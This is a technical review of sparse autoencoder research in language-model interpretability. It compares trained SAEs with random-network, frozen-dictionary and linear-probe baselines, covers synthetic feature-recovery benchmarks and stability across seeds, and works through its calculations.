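Suppose one latent responds only to "Tuesday". Its single share is 1, and since log 1 = 0, its entropy is 0. If a second latent has 90% of its activation on "Tuesday" and 10% on "Tues", its entropy in base 2 is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47. A third latent that divides its activation equally among "Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and "Thursday" has an entropy of 2. (The published values seem to use a different scale, since the noise control's latents respond to a wide mix of tokens and still average only 0.54.)

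Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random models, which means their late-layer latents still responded to one or a few tokens. The noise control had high entropy throughout.

Two of the published latents show how an average score hides the difference. In layer 20 of the trained model, one latent responds to the beginnings of surnames, such as those of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie. It has an entropy of 0.639 and a fuzzing score of 0.900. In layer 24 of the fully re-randomised model, another responds to the word "vegetables", with an entropy of 0 and a fuzzing score of 0.960. The surname latent scores lower even though it reflects something the model has learned about text.

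Plotting score against entropy for individual latents clearly separates the trained model from the random ones. In the random models, the more tokens a latent responds to, the worse its description predicts its responses. Some latents in the trained model have this problem too, but only the trained model also has latents that respond to many different tokens and have accurate descriptions.

Entropy alone would be a poor replacement for auto-interpretability, because latents that respond to an arbitrary mixture of tokens also score high. It also gives low scores to some learned latents that depend on context. In their one-layer model, Anthropic's researchers found some latents for "the" in mathematical text and others for "the" elsewhere. Each has an entropy of zero because it responds to only one token. Heap and colleagues call entropy an indirect and preliminary measure of how abstract a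 latent is, which seems right.

### Why random networks have readable latents

Part of the explanation is that every position in a text holds exactly one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. If z is a list with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other, and E is the embedding table with one column per token, then the embedding is x = Ez, a sum in which only one direction is active. This is true whether E is trained or random, as long as each token keeps the same column, which it does not in the noise control.

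Heap and colleagues propose that later random layers could keep the activations sparse by preserving the sparse structure of their input or by adding sparse structure of their own.

The argument for preservation takes one line of algebra. If x = Dz with z sparse, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the coefficients z are the same, so they are just as sparse. Take the small dictionary from the introduction, with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the input x be five times the third column, (3, 4). Let W have the rows (2, −1) and (1, 1). The output is Wx = (2, 7). The third column of WD is (0.4, 1.4), and the output is five times that column, so it still has only one active direction even though W is untrained.

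A matrix can make z harder to recover without changing it, for example by making two directions point almost the same way. Transformers also contain steps that aren't matrix multiplications, so the algebra doesn't cover a whole network. The residual stream reduces this problem, because each layer adds its output to a vector that still includes the original embedding.

To test whether a random network adds sparsity to its input, the team generated artificial data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. SAEs recovered these features almost perfectly when they had a suitable sparsity penalty and enough latents. The team then passed the data through a two-layer network with random weights and trained new SAEs on the output. They did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and spread but no underlying features. For each kind of data, they measured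 how much variance the SAEs explained at a given level of sparsity.

The SAEs did far better on the artificial data than on the noise before the data passed through the random network, but only slightly better afterwards, because the network had made even featureless noise fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely. This supports the idea that random layers add sparsity. It is also a reason for caution about the measure, since an SAE can explain a good share of the variance with few active latents even when there were no features to find.

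Heap and colleagues repeated the test with real word vectors from GloVe, which predates transformers, and with Pythia's own embeddings. The GloVe vectors were easier to reconstruct sparsely than matching noise, but by a smaller margin than the artificial data. As before, passing either the vectors or the noise through a random network made them easier to reconstruct sparsely. This test may understate how much structure a random transformer inherits from text, because it includes each word only once. In running text, common words recur often, and an SAE gains a lot by giving each one its own latent.

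The toy tests make both causes plausible but don't measure how much each contributes in a whole transformer, and Heap and colleagues left that question unresolved.

### Is the SAE wrong about a random network?

Heap and colleagues based their design on earlier sanity checks of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly drive an image classifier's decision. A saliency method that produces the same map for a trained and a random network is clearly suspect. A similar result is weaker evidence against SAEs, because a random transformer does represent the word "vegetables" along a consistent direction, and an SAE that assigns a latent to that direction has described the network correctly. Heap and colleagues also make this argument, saying that preserving or amplifying sparse structure is a basic form of computation and that the SAE may be capturing it accurately.

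They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs capture anything extra in trained transformers, not that SAEs fail to do so. They tested one family of models, one dataset and one model for writing descriptions.

Researchers who commented on the paper in a 2025 forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, mostly blamed the scoring. One pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, and that all the random-model examples in the paper's appendix were of this kind. Another would bet strongly that good SAEs find much worse latents in random networks than in trained ones. A commenter also suggested that no random transformer would have a latent that tracks a token's position in the text. That example is less convincing, since a random network that adds a fixed vector for each position could well have such latents.

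These replies defend SAEs, but they concede the point about the scores.

Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest making the test harder by checking descriptions against hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the right ones but shouldn't activate the latent. They also argue that the right control depends on the claim. A latent for a grammatical pattern should keep responding when the words change but the pattern stays, while a latent for a word needn't. Most of the random models' latents would probably fail the grammatical test, because different words enter the model as different vectors. They can fairly be described as latents for words, and would pass a test of that claim.

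### Measures that separate trained from random networks

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) looks at the connections between latents instead of their descriptions. The team, which overlaps with Heap and colleagues, trained two SAEs together, one on the input of an MLP and one on its output. They then measured how much each output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly. The table of these rates of change is the Jacobian, J.

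If an output latent for "Paris" depended only on the input latents for "France" and "capital", its row of J would have two large entries and the rest close to zero. In an ordinary pair of SAEs, the output latent may depend a little on every active input latent, which makes the computation hard to follow even if each latent is readable. Farnik and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the entries of J:

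loss = ||x − x̂||² + ||y − ŷ||² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

Here x and y are the MLP's input and output, the hats mark their reconstructions, and the squared errors are averages. With 32,000 latents on each side, J has about a billion entries per token. But TopK leaves only k latents active on each side, so with k = 32 at most 1,024 entries are nonzero. When only these entries were computed, training a pair of SAEs on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE.

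The penalty made J much sparser and, at a well-chosen λ, barely affected reconstruction. Auto-interpretability scores also barely changed, so they are weak evidence of whether the connections between latents are simple.

Farnik and colleagues then repeated the analysis on re-randomised models. In the Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, J had far fewer large entries when the network was trained than when it was random. The difference was modest with ordinary SAEs and grew with the penalty, because the trained network's connections became sparse much more readily than the random network's.

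A Jacobian describes only small changes, so a larger change to an input latent might have a large effect even where the entry is near zero. To check, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from active input latents, whose median value was about 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs of input and output latents, the size of the change in the output latent was almost exactly what the Jacobian predicted. The method covers only one MLP at a time, and they described the comparison with random networks as preliminary. The comparison is good evidence that training gives the MLP simpler connections between latents, but it doesn't identify which latents are learned.

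A random network can match a trained one on fuzzing but not on J, probably because a fuzzing score depends only on which text activates a latent, while the Jacobian, like Anthropic's output predictions, depends on what the network does with that latent. Information about the word "vegetables" can reach a late layer through random weights, but there is no reason to expect those weights to use it in an orderly way.

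*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeats the comparison on a different model, using the same SAE architecture and settings for a trained GPT-2 and a randomly initialised one. The random model's SAEs again reached high detection scores. As another measure, the paper trains several SAEs from different random starts and checks whether each latent's direction recurs across runs. The random model's latents didn't recur.

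This is a little surprising, because if the random model's latents track single tokens, and each token has a fixed direction, different SAEs should find the same latents. They may not because many of the latents combine unrelated tokens. In the random Pythia models, one latent responds to both "literature" and "Palestine", and another run might well pair "literature" with something else. If so, checking whether latents recur across runs detects arbitrary groupings that still get good auto-interpretability scores. Recurrence isn't a complete test of a latent, since an SAE could find the same meaningless direction every time.

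Other researchers have tried to replace written descriptions with labelled concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests SAEs on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Its scores measure how well latents match the labelled concepts, and they drop sharply when an untrained SAE or random activations replace the trained SAE. Several established measures fail the same check.

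That is encouraging, but random activations are an easier baseline to beat than a random network. Heap and colleagues' auto-interpretability scores also distinguished trained models from pure noise, and failed only when the network was random but each word kept a consistent vector. The concept scores still need to be tested in that case. The untrained SAE baseline tests how much the SAE's own training contributes, which Korznikov and colleagues examined by fixing parts of the SAE at random values.

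## Sparse autoencoders with random parts held fixed

Random directions were already one of the baselines in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. They compared SAE latents from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model with four other sets of directions in its residual stream:

- random directions
- the default basis, meaning the individual numbers in the activation vector
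- the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), which picks perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most
- the directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are as far as possible from a bell curve

GPT-4 read five passages on which a direction was strongly active and wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's activity, token by token, on ten more passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity, averaged over 150 directions of each kind.

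In the early layers, the SAE's latents scored far above everything else, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4, ICA, the best alternative, scored about as high, and in the last layer the SAE was barely ahead. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that features in later layers may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. The default basis did no better than random directions.

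This random baseline was fairly easy to beat. It only set a random direction's negative values to zero, so the direction could be active on a large share of tokens, and no short description covers that much text. An SAE latent has a learned offset that keeps it inactive most of the time. Cunningham and colleagues considered whether this difference made the comparison unfair and reported, based on a separate check, that it didn't explain the gap. Even so, a random direction is harder to beat when the rest of the system can adapt to it during training.

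### Three partly frozen SAEs

In February 2026 Korznikov and colleagues tested three versions of the random-dictionary baseline, all on ordinary trained language models:

- *Frozen Decoder*: the decoder's directions are random and never change. Training sets the encoder and the offsets, so the SAE can learn when to use each direction but not where it points.
- *Frozen Encoder*: the encoder's weights are random and never change. Training sets the decoder and each latent's threshold, so the SAE can learn what a latent adds to the reconstruction but has little control over which text activates it.
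- *Soft-Frozen Decoder*: the decoder's directions start out random and can move, but only while their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. Everything else trains freely.

(The cosine similarity of two directions is the dot product of their vectors after scaling both to length one. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The idea for the third version came from watching an SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, against 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that most of an SAE's reconstruction quality comes from small adjustments to random directions, which they call lazy training.

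The random weights were drawn in two ways. One makes every direction equally likely. The other matches the covariance of the model's real activations, so directions along which the activations vary more come up more often. The main Frozen Decoder results use the second method, so this baseline contains some information about the data before training starts, as Coates and Ng's Gaussian dictionary did through whitening. The paper doesn't test a decoder made of randomly chosen activations, the counterpart of Coates and Ng's random patches.

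The experiments use layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google, and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. The SAEs have 32 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, or 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Training each one on 500 million tokens of web text took about 12 hours on one graphics card. The detailed comparisons use BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with an average of 160 active latents per token.

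Korznikov and colleagues measured explained variance, auto-interpretability, sparse probing on the earlier five-dataset version of the SAEBench test, and causal editing. For auto-interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 random latents. For each one, it then tried to tell 50 passages that activated the latent from 50 that didn't. The score is its accuracy, so chance is 0.5.

### The editing test

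The editing test comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, a benchmark of how well an interpretability method can change one attribute of a person, place or thing without disturbing the others. Suppose a language model says that Paris is in France. With an SAE, the test goes like this:

1. Encode the model's activations for "Paris" and for "Tokyo", which gives two lists of latent values.
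2. Train a mask, a yes-or-no choice for each latent, that picks which values to copy from Tokyo's list into Paris's.
3. Decode the mixed list and put the result back into the residual stream.
4. Let the model finish sentences about Paris.

A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken in Paris as French. The cause score is how often the targeted attribute changes, and the isolation score is how often the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

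An edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, which average to 0.5. An edit that copies everything from Tokyo also averages near 0.5, because it changes the country and the language together. So a score of 0.55 is a very weak result. The mask also learns from examples of the desired edits and can choose from tens of thousands of latents, so part of a good score may come from the mask rather than the dictionary.

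### Do the baselines match trained SAEs?

The abstract says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Others have repeated the claim in that form, including Chanin, who also uses the word "match" when summarising the paper. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three random seeds. Each baseline uses the random draw that Korznikov and colleagues chose for their main results.

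| Measure | Model, layer | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Gemma, 12 | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| | Gemma, 19 | 0.887 | 0.812 | 0.555 | 0.562 |
| | Llama, 16 | 0.805 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.424 |
| Probing, one latent | Gemma, 12 | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| | Gemma, 19 | 0.806 | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.722 |
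| | Llama, 16 | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Probing, five latents | Gemma, 12 | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| | Gemma, 19 | 0.900 | 0.823 | 0.818 | 0.812 |
| | Llama, 16 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.798 |
| Editing | Gemma, 12 | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |
| | Gemma, 19 | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.493 | 0.492 |
| | Llama, 16 | 0.533 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.492 |

The headline figures come from the first row of each group, and from different baselines. The probing score of 0.69 is from the Frozen Decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing, and the editing score of 0.73 is from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scored only 0.66 on probing. For BatchTopK on this layer, no single random SAE does everything nearly as well as a trained one, although a reader of the abstract could easily think that one does.

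Raw probing scores also understate the gaps, because guessing alone gives 0.5. Full training gains 0.221 over chance and the Frozen Decoder gains 0.192, or 87% as much, which is still impressive for random directions. The Soft-Frozen Decoder gets 72% of the full-training gain, and the Frozen Encoder gets 62%. Korznikov and colleagues report gaps of 3% to 8% in five-latent probing, but these are percentages of the whole score. The largest gap, on layer 19 of Gemma, is about 18% of the gain over chance.

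The same correction changes the editing results more. On layer 12 of Gemma, the Soft-Frozen Decoder matches full training, while the Frozen Decoder gets about a quarter of full training's gain over 0.5. On the other two layers, even the fully trained SAEs barely edit anything, scoring 0.51 and 0.53. Those scores are easy to match, so those layers give little evidence about whether training helps.

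The revised paper includes significance tests for 30 comparisons on each measure, covering five versions of the baselines, two SAE types and three layers. Full training did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on one-latent probing and 20 on editing. Against the two fully frozen designs, it did significantly better in 19 of 24 comparisons on probing and 20 of 24 on editing. Against the Soft-Frozen Decoder, it did so in 2 of 6 on probing and none of 6 on editing.

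With only three seeds per SAE, though, the tests can miss sizeable differences, so a non-significant result doesn't show that two SAEs perform equally well. On layer 19, the Soft-Frozen Decoder's probing score is 0.048 lower than the trained SAE's, yet the difference isn't significant. Chanin measured how much SAEBench scores vary when only the evaluation's random seed changes, and found that single-seed differences in one-latent probing are unreliable below 0.035. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, although averaging over three seeds makes it more reliable. The threshold is 0.004 for the newer, larger version of the probing test, so rerunning the frozen baselines on that version would probably settle whether the gap is real.

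There is a more basic problem with using a frozen decoder to test interpretability or probing. Both measures depend only on when a latent is active, and the encoder decides that. The Frozen Decoder and the Soft-Frozen Decoder both have fully trained encoders. Their good scores show that an SAE doesn't need learned decoder directions to get useful latents, but they don't show that it can do without learning. (Coates and Ng's dictionary and encoder swaps had already shown how much of a result the encoder can account for.)

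The Frozen Encoder is the better baseline for these two measures, and it performs worse. About 30% of its latents had auto-interpretability scores above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE's latents averaged 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder's 0.88. Some of the Frozen Encoder's latents are still surprisingly easy to interpret, including one for the names of sports teams. Korznikov and colleagues attribute these to the size of the dictionary, since a few of 73,728 random latents will match a concept by chance.

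They also compared trained SAEs with entirely random ones on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, by looking at which photographs activated the latents that rarely fire. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 were clearly more coherent than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### How far a nearly frozen direction can move

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the baseline that comes closest to full training, so it matters how random it is. Its rule allows more movement than a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction might suggest. For example, if the start is (1, 0) and the target is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to it, the rule allows a move to (0.8, 0.6). That vector has a similarity of 0.8 with the start and 0.6 with the target.

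Nothing about this depends on having two dimensions. If a direction's initial similarity with some target is c, and training must keep its similarity with the start at τ or more, the closest it can get to the target is

τc + √(1 − τ²) √(1 − c²)

as long as c is below τ. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The similarity between a fixed target and a random direction varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest to the target is typically a little over four standard deviations out, at about 0.09. (The usual quick estimate, √(2 ln 73,728 / 2,304), gives 0.10.) With c = 0.09 and τ = 0.8, the formula gives 0.67.

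The closest direction in a fully frozen dictionary has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with a typical target, while a soft-frozen dictionary can have a direction at 0.67. This raises the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the target from under 1% to about 45%. Even a direction that starts exactly perpendicular to the target can reach 0.6, so every latent in the dictionary has room to learn something.

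Korznikov and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They calculate a probability of at most 4.67 × 10⁻³¹⁶ that a given feature direction falls within the allowed region of any latent, and conclude that the Soft-Frozen Decoder can't be aligning with meaningful features. But this bound applies to a latent pointing exactly at the target, which requires a random start with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to it. Such a start is almost impossible in 2,304 dimensions. A similarity of 0.67 to the target doesn't require an unusually close start, so the bound doesn't rule it out.

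How much this matters depends on how close a direction needs to be to its target. The synthetic experiments in the same paper count a feature as recovered when the similarity is above 0.8, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder's directions have essentially no chance of reaching that either. But they can still be far from random, and an edit along a direction that is 45% target may work quite well if the rest is harmless noise.

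The paper's test of stricter limits fits this reading. The next table shows the measured scores for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma alongside the closest possible similarity, calculated from the formula above. All the directions start from the draw that makes every direction equally likely, so the Frozen Decoder's figures differ from those in the previous table.

| Lowest similarity with the start | Closest possible similarity with a target | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
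|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0.09 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Probing and editing scores change little between limits of 0.80 and 0.95, which Korznikov and colleagues take as a sign that these measures can't confirm learning. But compared with the first row, letting the directions move as far as the 0.95 limit allows raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and triples the editing score's margin over 0.5. So a small amount of learning in the decoder helps a lot, at least with editing. Probing scores don't rise in the same way, which makes sense if probing depends on the encoder.

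### Recovering known features

None of these tests can check whether an SAE has found the features that a language model uses, because nobody has a list of those features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the features, and made each input by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a similarity above 0.8 with it.

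In the more realistic version, a few features are common and most are rare, with frequencies ranging from about three in a million inputs to about 6% of inputs. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, with explained variance of about 0.71, while TopK SAEs recovered 43%. (A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the input using only its own latents.)

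The 7% to 9% of features that were recovered were almost all among the most common ones, which makes the result somewhat less bad than it sounds. If they were exactly the most common ones, they would account for roughly 50% to 60% of all feature occurrences, and TopK's 43% would account for nearly 99%. Missing so many features is still a serious failure if the aim is a complete list, and a safety researcher may care most about a feature that rarely occurs.

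The contrast is starker when all features occur equally often. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered 3 of 3,200 features at an explained variance of 0.67, while TopK recovered 99.9%. All three use the same kind of encoder and decoder and differ mainly in the rule that decides which latents stay active. TopK's success therefore shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features and that an SAE could represent them, so the other two must have failed because of how they trained.

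The paper's conclusion became more cautious between versions. The first version's abstract said that SAEs "fail at their core task", though its main text covered only BatchTopK and JumpReLU on this data and left further comparisons to an appendix. The abstract of the version listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning says that three of four SAE types recover few features, and that strong reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery. It also drops the claim that SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, and concludes instead that current metrics can't establish that they do.

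Korznikov and colleagues dismiss TopK's success as an artefact of the artificial setting because, on Gemma's activations, frozen versions of TopK again came close to the fully trained one. This argument is circular. If probing, editing and interpretability scores can't show whether an SAE has learned the true features, similar scores can't show that TopK failed to learn them.

The artificial data is also unusually crowded. Together, the 20 active directions add interference to the reading along every other direction, with a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45, if the active features have strength 1. Suppose an encoder had all 3,200 correct directions and took the dot product of the input with each. About 10 active features would give a reading above 1, but so would about 40 inactive ones. Even with a perfect dictionary, an encoder that works in one pass can't reliably distinguish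 active features from inactive ones.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active. The same calculation gives interference of about 0.21, and almost no inactive feature would reach 1. (With 160 active directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.26, if the SAE's number of active latents is right.) The features are more realistic in other ways too. Some tend to occur together, and 10,880 form trees in which a specific feature, like "golden retriever", can be active only if a more general one, like "dog", is.

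Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because they think SAEs for language models are also always too small. They paired latents with true features one to one and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. No SAE type came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs learned the best features despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their active latents one at a time, reconstructed well but learned worse features, because the extra flexibility let them exploit the interference between directions. These results support Korznikov and colleagues' main point about reconstruction.

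The two teams disagree about which SAEs are best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four types on SynthSAEBench, TopK again came first and Matryoshka came last:

| SAE type | Explained variance, 20 active | Feature recovery, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Feature recovery, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
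| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The way recovery is measured could partly explain the disagreement. Recovery here is each true feature's similarity to its closest latent, averaged over all true features. This average includes features that the SAE has too few latents to represent. One-to-one pairing scores only as many features as there are latents, so it favors an SAE that learns some features very well. The sparsity levels also differ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used between 15 and 45 active latents, close to the true 34, and found that Matryoshka SAEs did worse at the low end because many of their latents never became active. Neither difference explains why TopK did much better than BatchTopK, since the two designs usually perform similarly.

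Chanin used the same artificial data to check the benchmarks. Sparse probing scores tended to be higher for SAEs whose directions were closer to the true ones, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that combine several features. But an SAE can get a nearly perfect probing score even when its directions are well short of correct. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' average similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Editing and auto-interpretability can't be checked this way because they need real text.

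### SAEs that differ only in their random start

If an SAE mostly makes small adjustments to random directions, two SAEs with different random starts should learn different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose tested this on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed.

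The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 latents on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

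The 42% is hard to reconcile with a strong version of lazy training. In 768 dimensions, the nearest of 32,768 random directions to a given target has a similarity of only about 0.15 to it. Suppose two latents from different runs have a similarity of 0.7 because both learned the same target, and their remaining components are unrelated. Each must then have a similarity of about 0.84 to the target, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. Even a latent that started at the nearest random direction would have to move until its similarity to its starting point was about 0.66, below the Soft-Frozen Decoder's minimum of 0.8.

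The remaining 58% fit the theory better. The amount of training may also matter, because Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds, and they trained their SAEs on 16 times as many tokens as Korznikov and colleagues did. With longer training, the SAEs with no frozen parts might have outperformed the frozen baselines by a wider margin.

Latents shared between SAEs had better auto-interpretability scores on average, but many that appeared in only one SAE also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A researcher who had trained only that other SAE would have had no sign that the first latent was missing. The most frequently active latents tended to appear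 in every SAE, and the rarest tended to appear in just one. Similarly, the SAEs trained on artificial data recovered mainly the common features.

Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, so making an SAE bigger doesn't bring it closer to a single complete list. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not the list of features that the model truly uses. The instability depends on the type of SAE. ReLU SAEs with the older L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents recurred. TopK SAEs recovered by far the most features on the artificial data, but they are among the less repeatable designs on real models.

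## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The next baseline, the linear probe, is a simple method rather than a random one. The task is to use a language model's activations to classify a text, for example by whether it is spam, concerns Italy or asks for help with a crime. Linear probes had already beaten SAE latents easily on the board games. In early 2025 two teams made the same comparison on ordinary text, in conditions where they thought SAEs had a good chance of doing better.

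### Building a classifier from latents

Both kinds of classifier start from the same labelled texts. The researcher runs each text through the language model and saves one layer's activations, usually at the last token, where attention has had a chance to gather information from the rest of the text. A linear probe trains directly on that vector. An SAE probe takes three steps:

1. Pass the vector through the SAE's encoder to get the latent values.
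2. For each latent, compare its average value on the positive examples with its average on the negative ones, and keep the k latents with the largest differences.
3. Train a linear classifier on those k values.

Suppose the task is to pick out basketball players from a list of athletes. A latent for basketball might average 4.0 on the basketball players and 0.1 on the other athletes, and it would be kept because the difference, 3.9, is large. A latent for capitalised names might average 2.0 on both groups, so it would be dropped.

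An SAE computes its latents from the same activations that a linear probe uses, so it can't add information about a text, and it loses some because its reconstruction is imperfect. If a probe on SAE latents does better than a probe on the activations, the reason must be its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rule a learning method favours before it sees any data.

A linear probe can be flexible enough to memorise its training labels. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model used in several of these tests, has 3,584 numbers in its residual stream, so a probe on it has 3,584 weights and an offset. Such a probe can fit almost any set of labels on up to 3,585 texts, even labels assigned by coin flips. A penalty on large weights makes memorising harder but doesn't rule it out.

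A rule that uses one latent is much less flexible. Suppose an SAE has 131,072 irrelevant latents, each equally likely to be on or off for any text. The chance that a given latent matches n labels by luck is 1 in 2ⁿ. Since 131,072 is 2¹⁷, about one irrelevant latent will match 17 labels, but the chance that any matches 30 is only about 1 in 8,000. A few dozen labels could therefore be enough to find the right latent, if the SAE has one. A few wrong labels would also do less damage, because a single latent can't be adjusted to fit them.

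### A test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this argument on 113 yes-or-no tasks. They ranged from simple ones, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to harder ones, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another.

The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and the SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google trained. The team built SAE probes that each used 16 or 128 latents, drawn from SAEs of three sizes, from about 16,000 latents to a million. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

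With this many methods and tasks, an SAE probe is bound to win sometimes by luck. The team therefore used a rule it called the "quiver of arrows", in which a practitioner chooses the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and only then measures it on test data. The team applied the rule with and without SAE probes among the available methods.

For example, suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 on the validation data and an SAE probe scores 0.93, so the practitioner picks the SAE probe. If it then scores 0.89 on the test data, where logistic regression would have scored 0.90, having the SAE probe as an option has lowered the test score by 0.01.

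With plenty of balanced, correctly labelled data, the rule picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This wasn't very surprising, because a good inductive bias matters least when labels are plentiful. The team then made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Difficulty | What the team varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes | No average gain at any size |
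| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes | No average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain at any noise level |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with translated or altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

The quiver rule doesn't work for the last two, because the validation data no longer resembles the test data. With very few labels, the problem is that several methods often tie with perfect validation scores. The team broke these ties in favour of SAEs, so the quiver often contained an SAE probe's result, but the average still didn't improve.

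The rule is slightly unfair to SAEs in another way, since adding several SAE probes makes it more likely that one will get a high validation score by luck. But the team also compared average scores and found that SAE probes did worse. The team repeated every condition except shifted data on Llama-3.1-8B and got similar results.

### A latent for "living room" in English

One of the shifted tasks shows how an SAE probe can fail. The classifier learned to detect the phrase "living room" from English sentences and was tested on French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the eight latents that best separated the English examples. The table shows the AUROC of four of them, each used alone.

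| Description of the latent | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Technical terms in computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Indoor places and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Laboratory objects and materials | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The living-room latent never activates on the French translation, though it looks like what an SAE should find and anyone checking it only on English would think it was excellent. The laboratory latent, which seems unrelated to the task, did slightly better on French.

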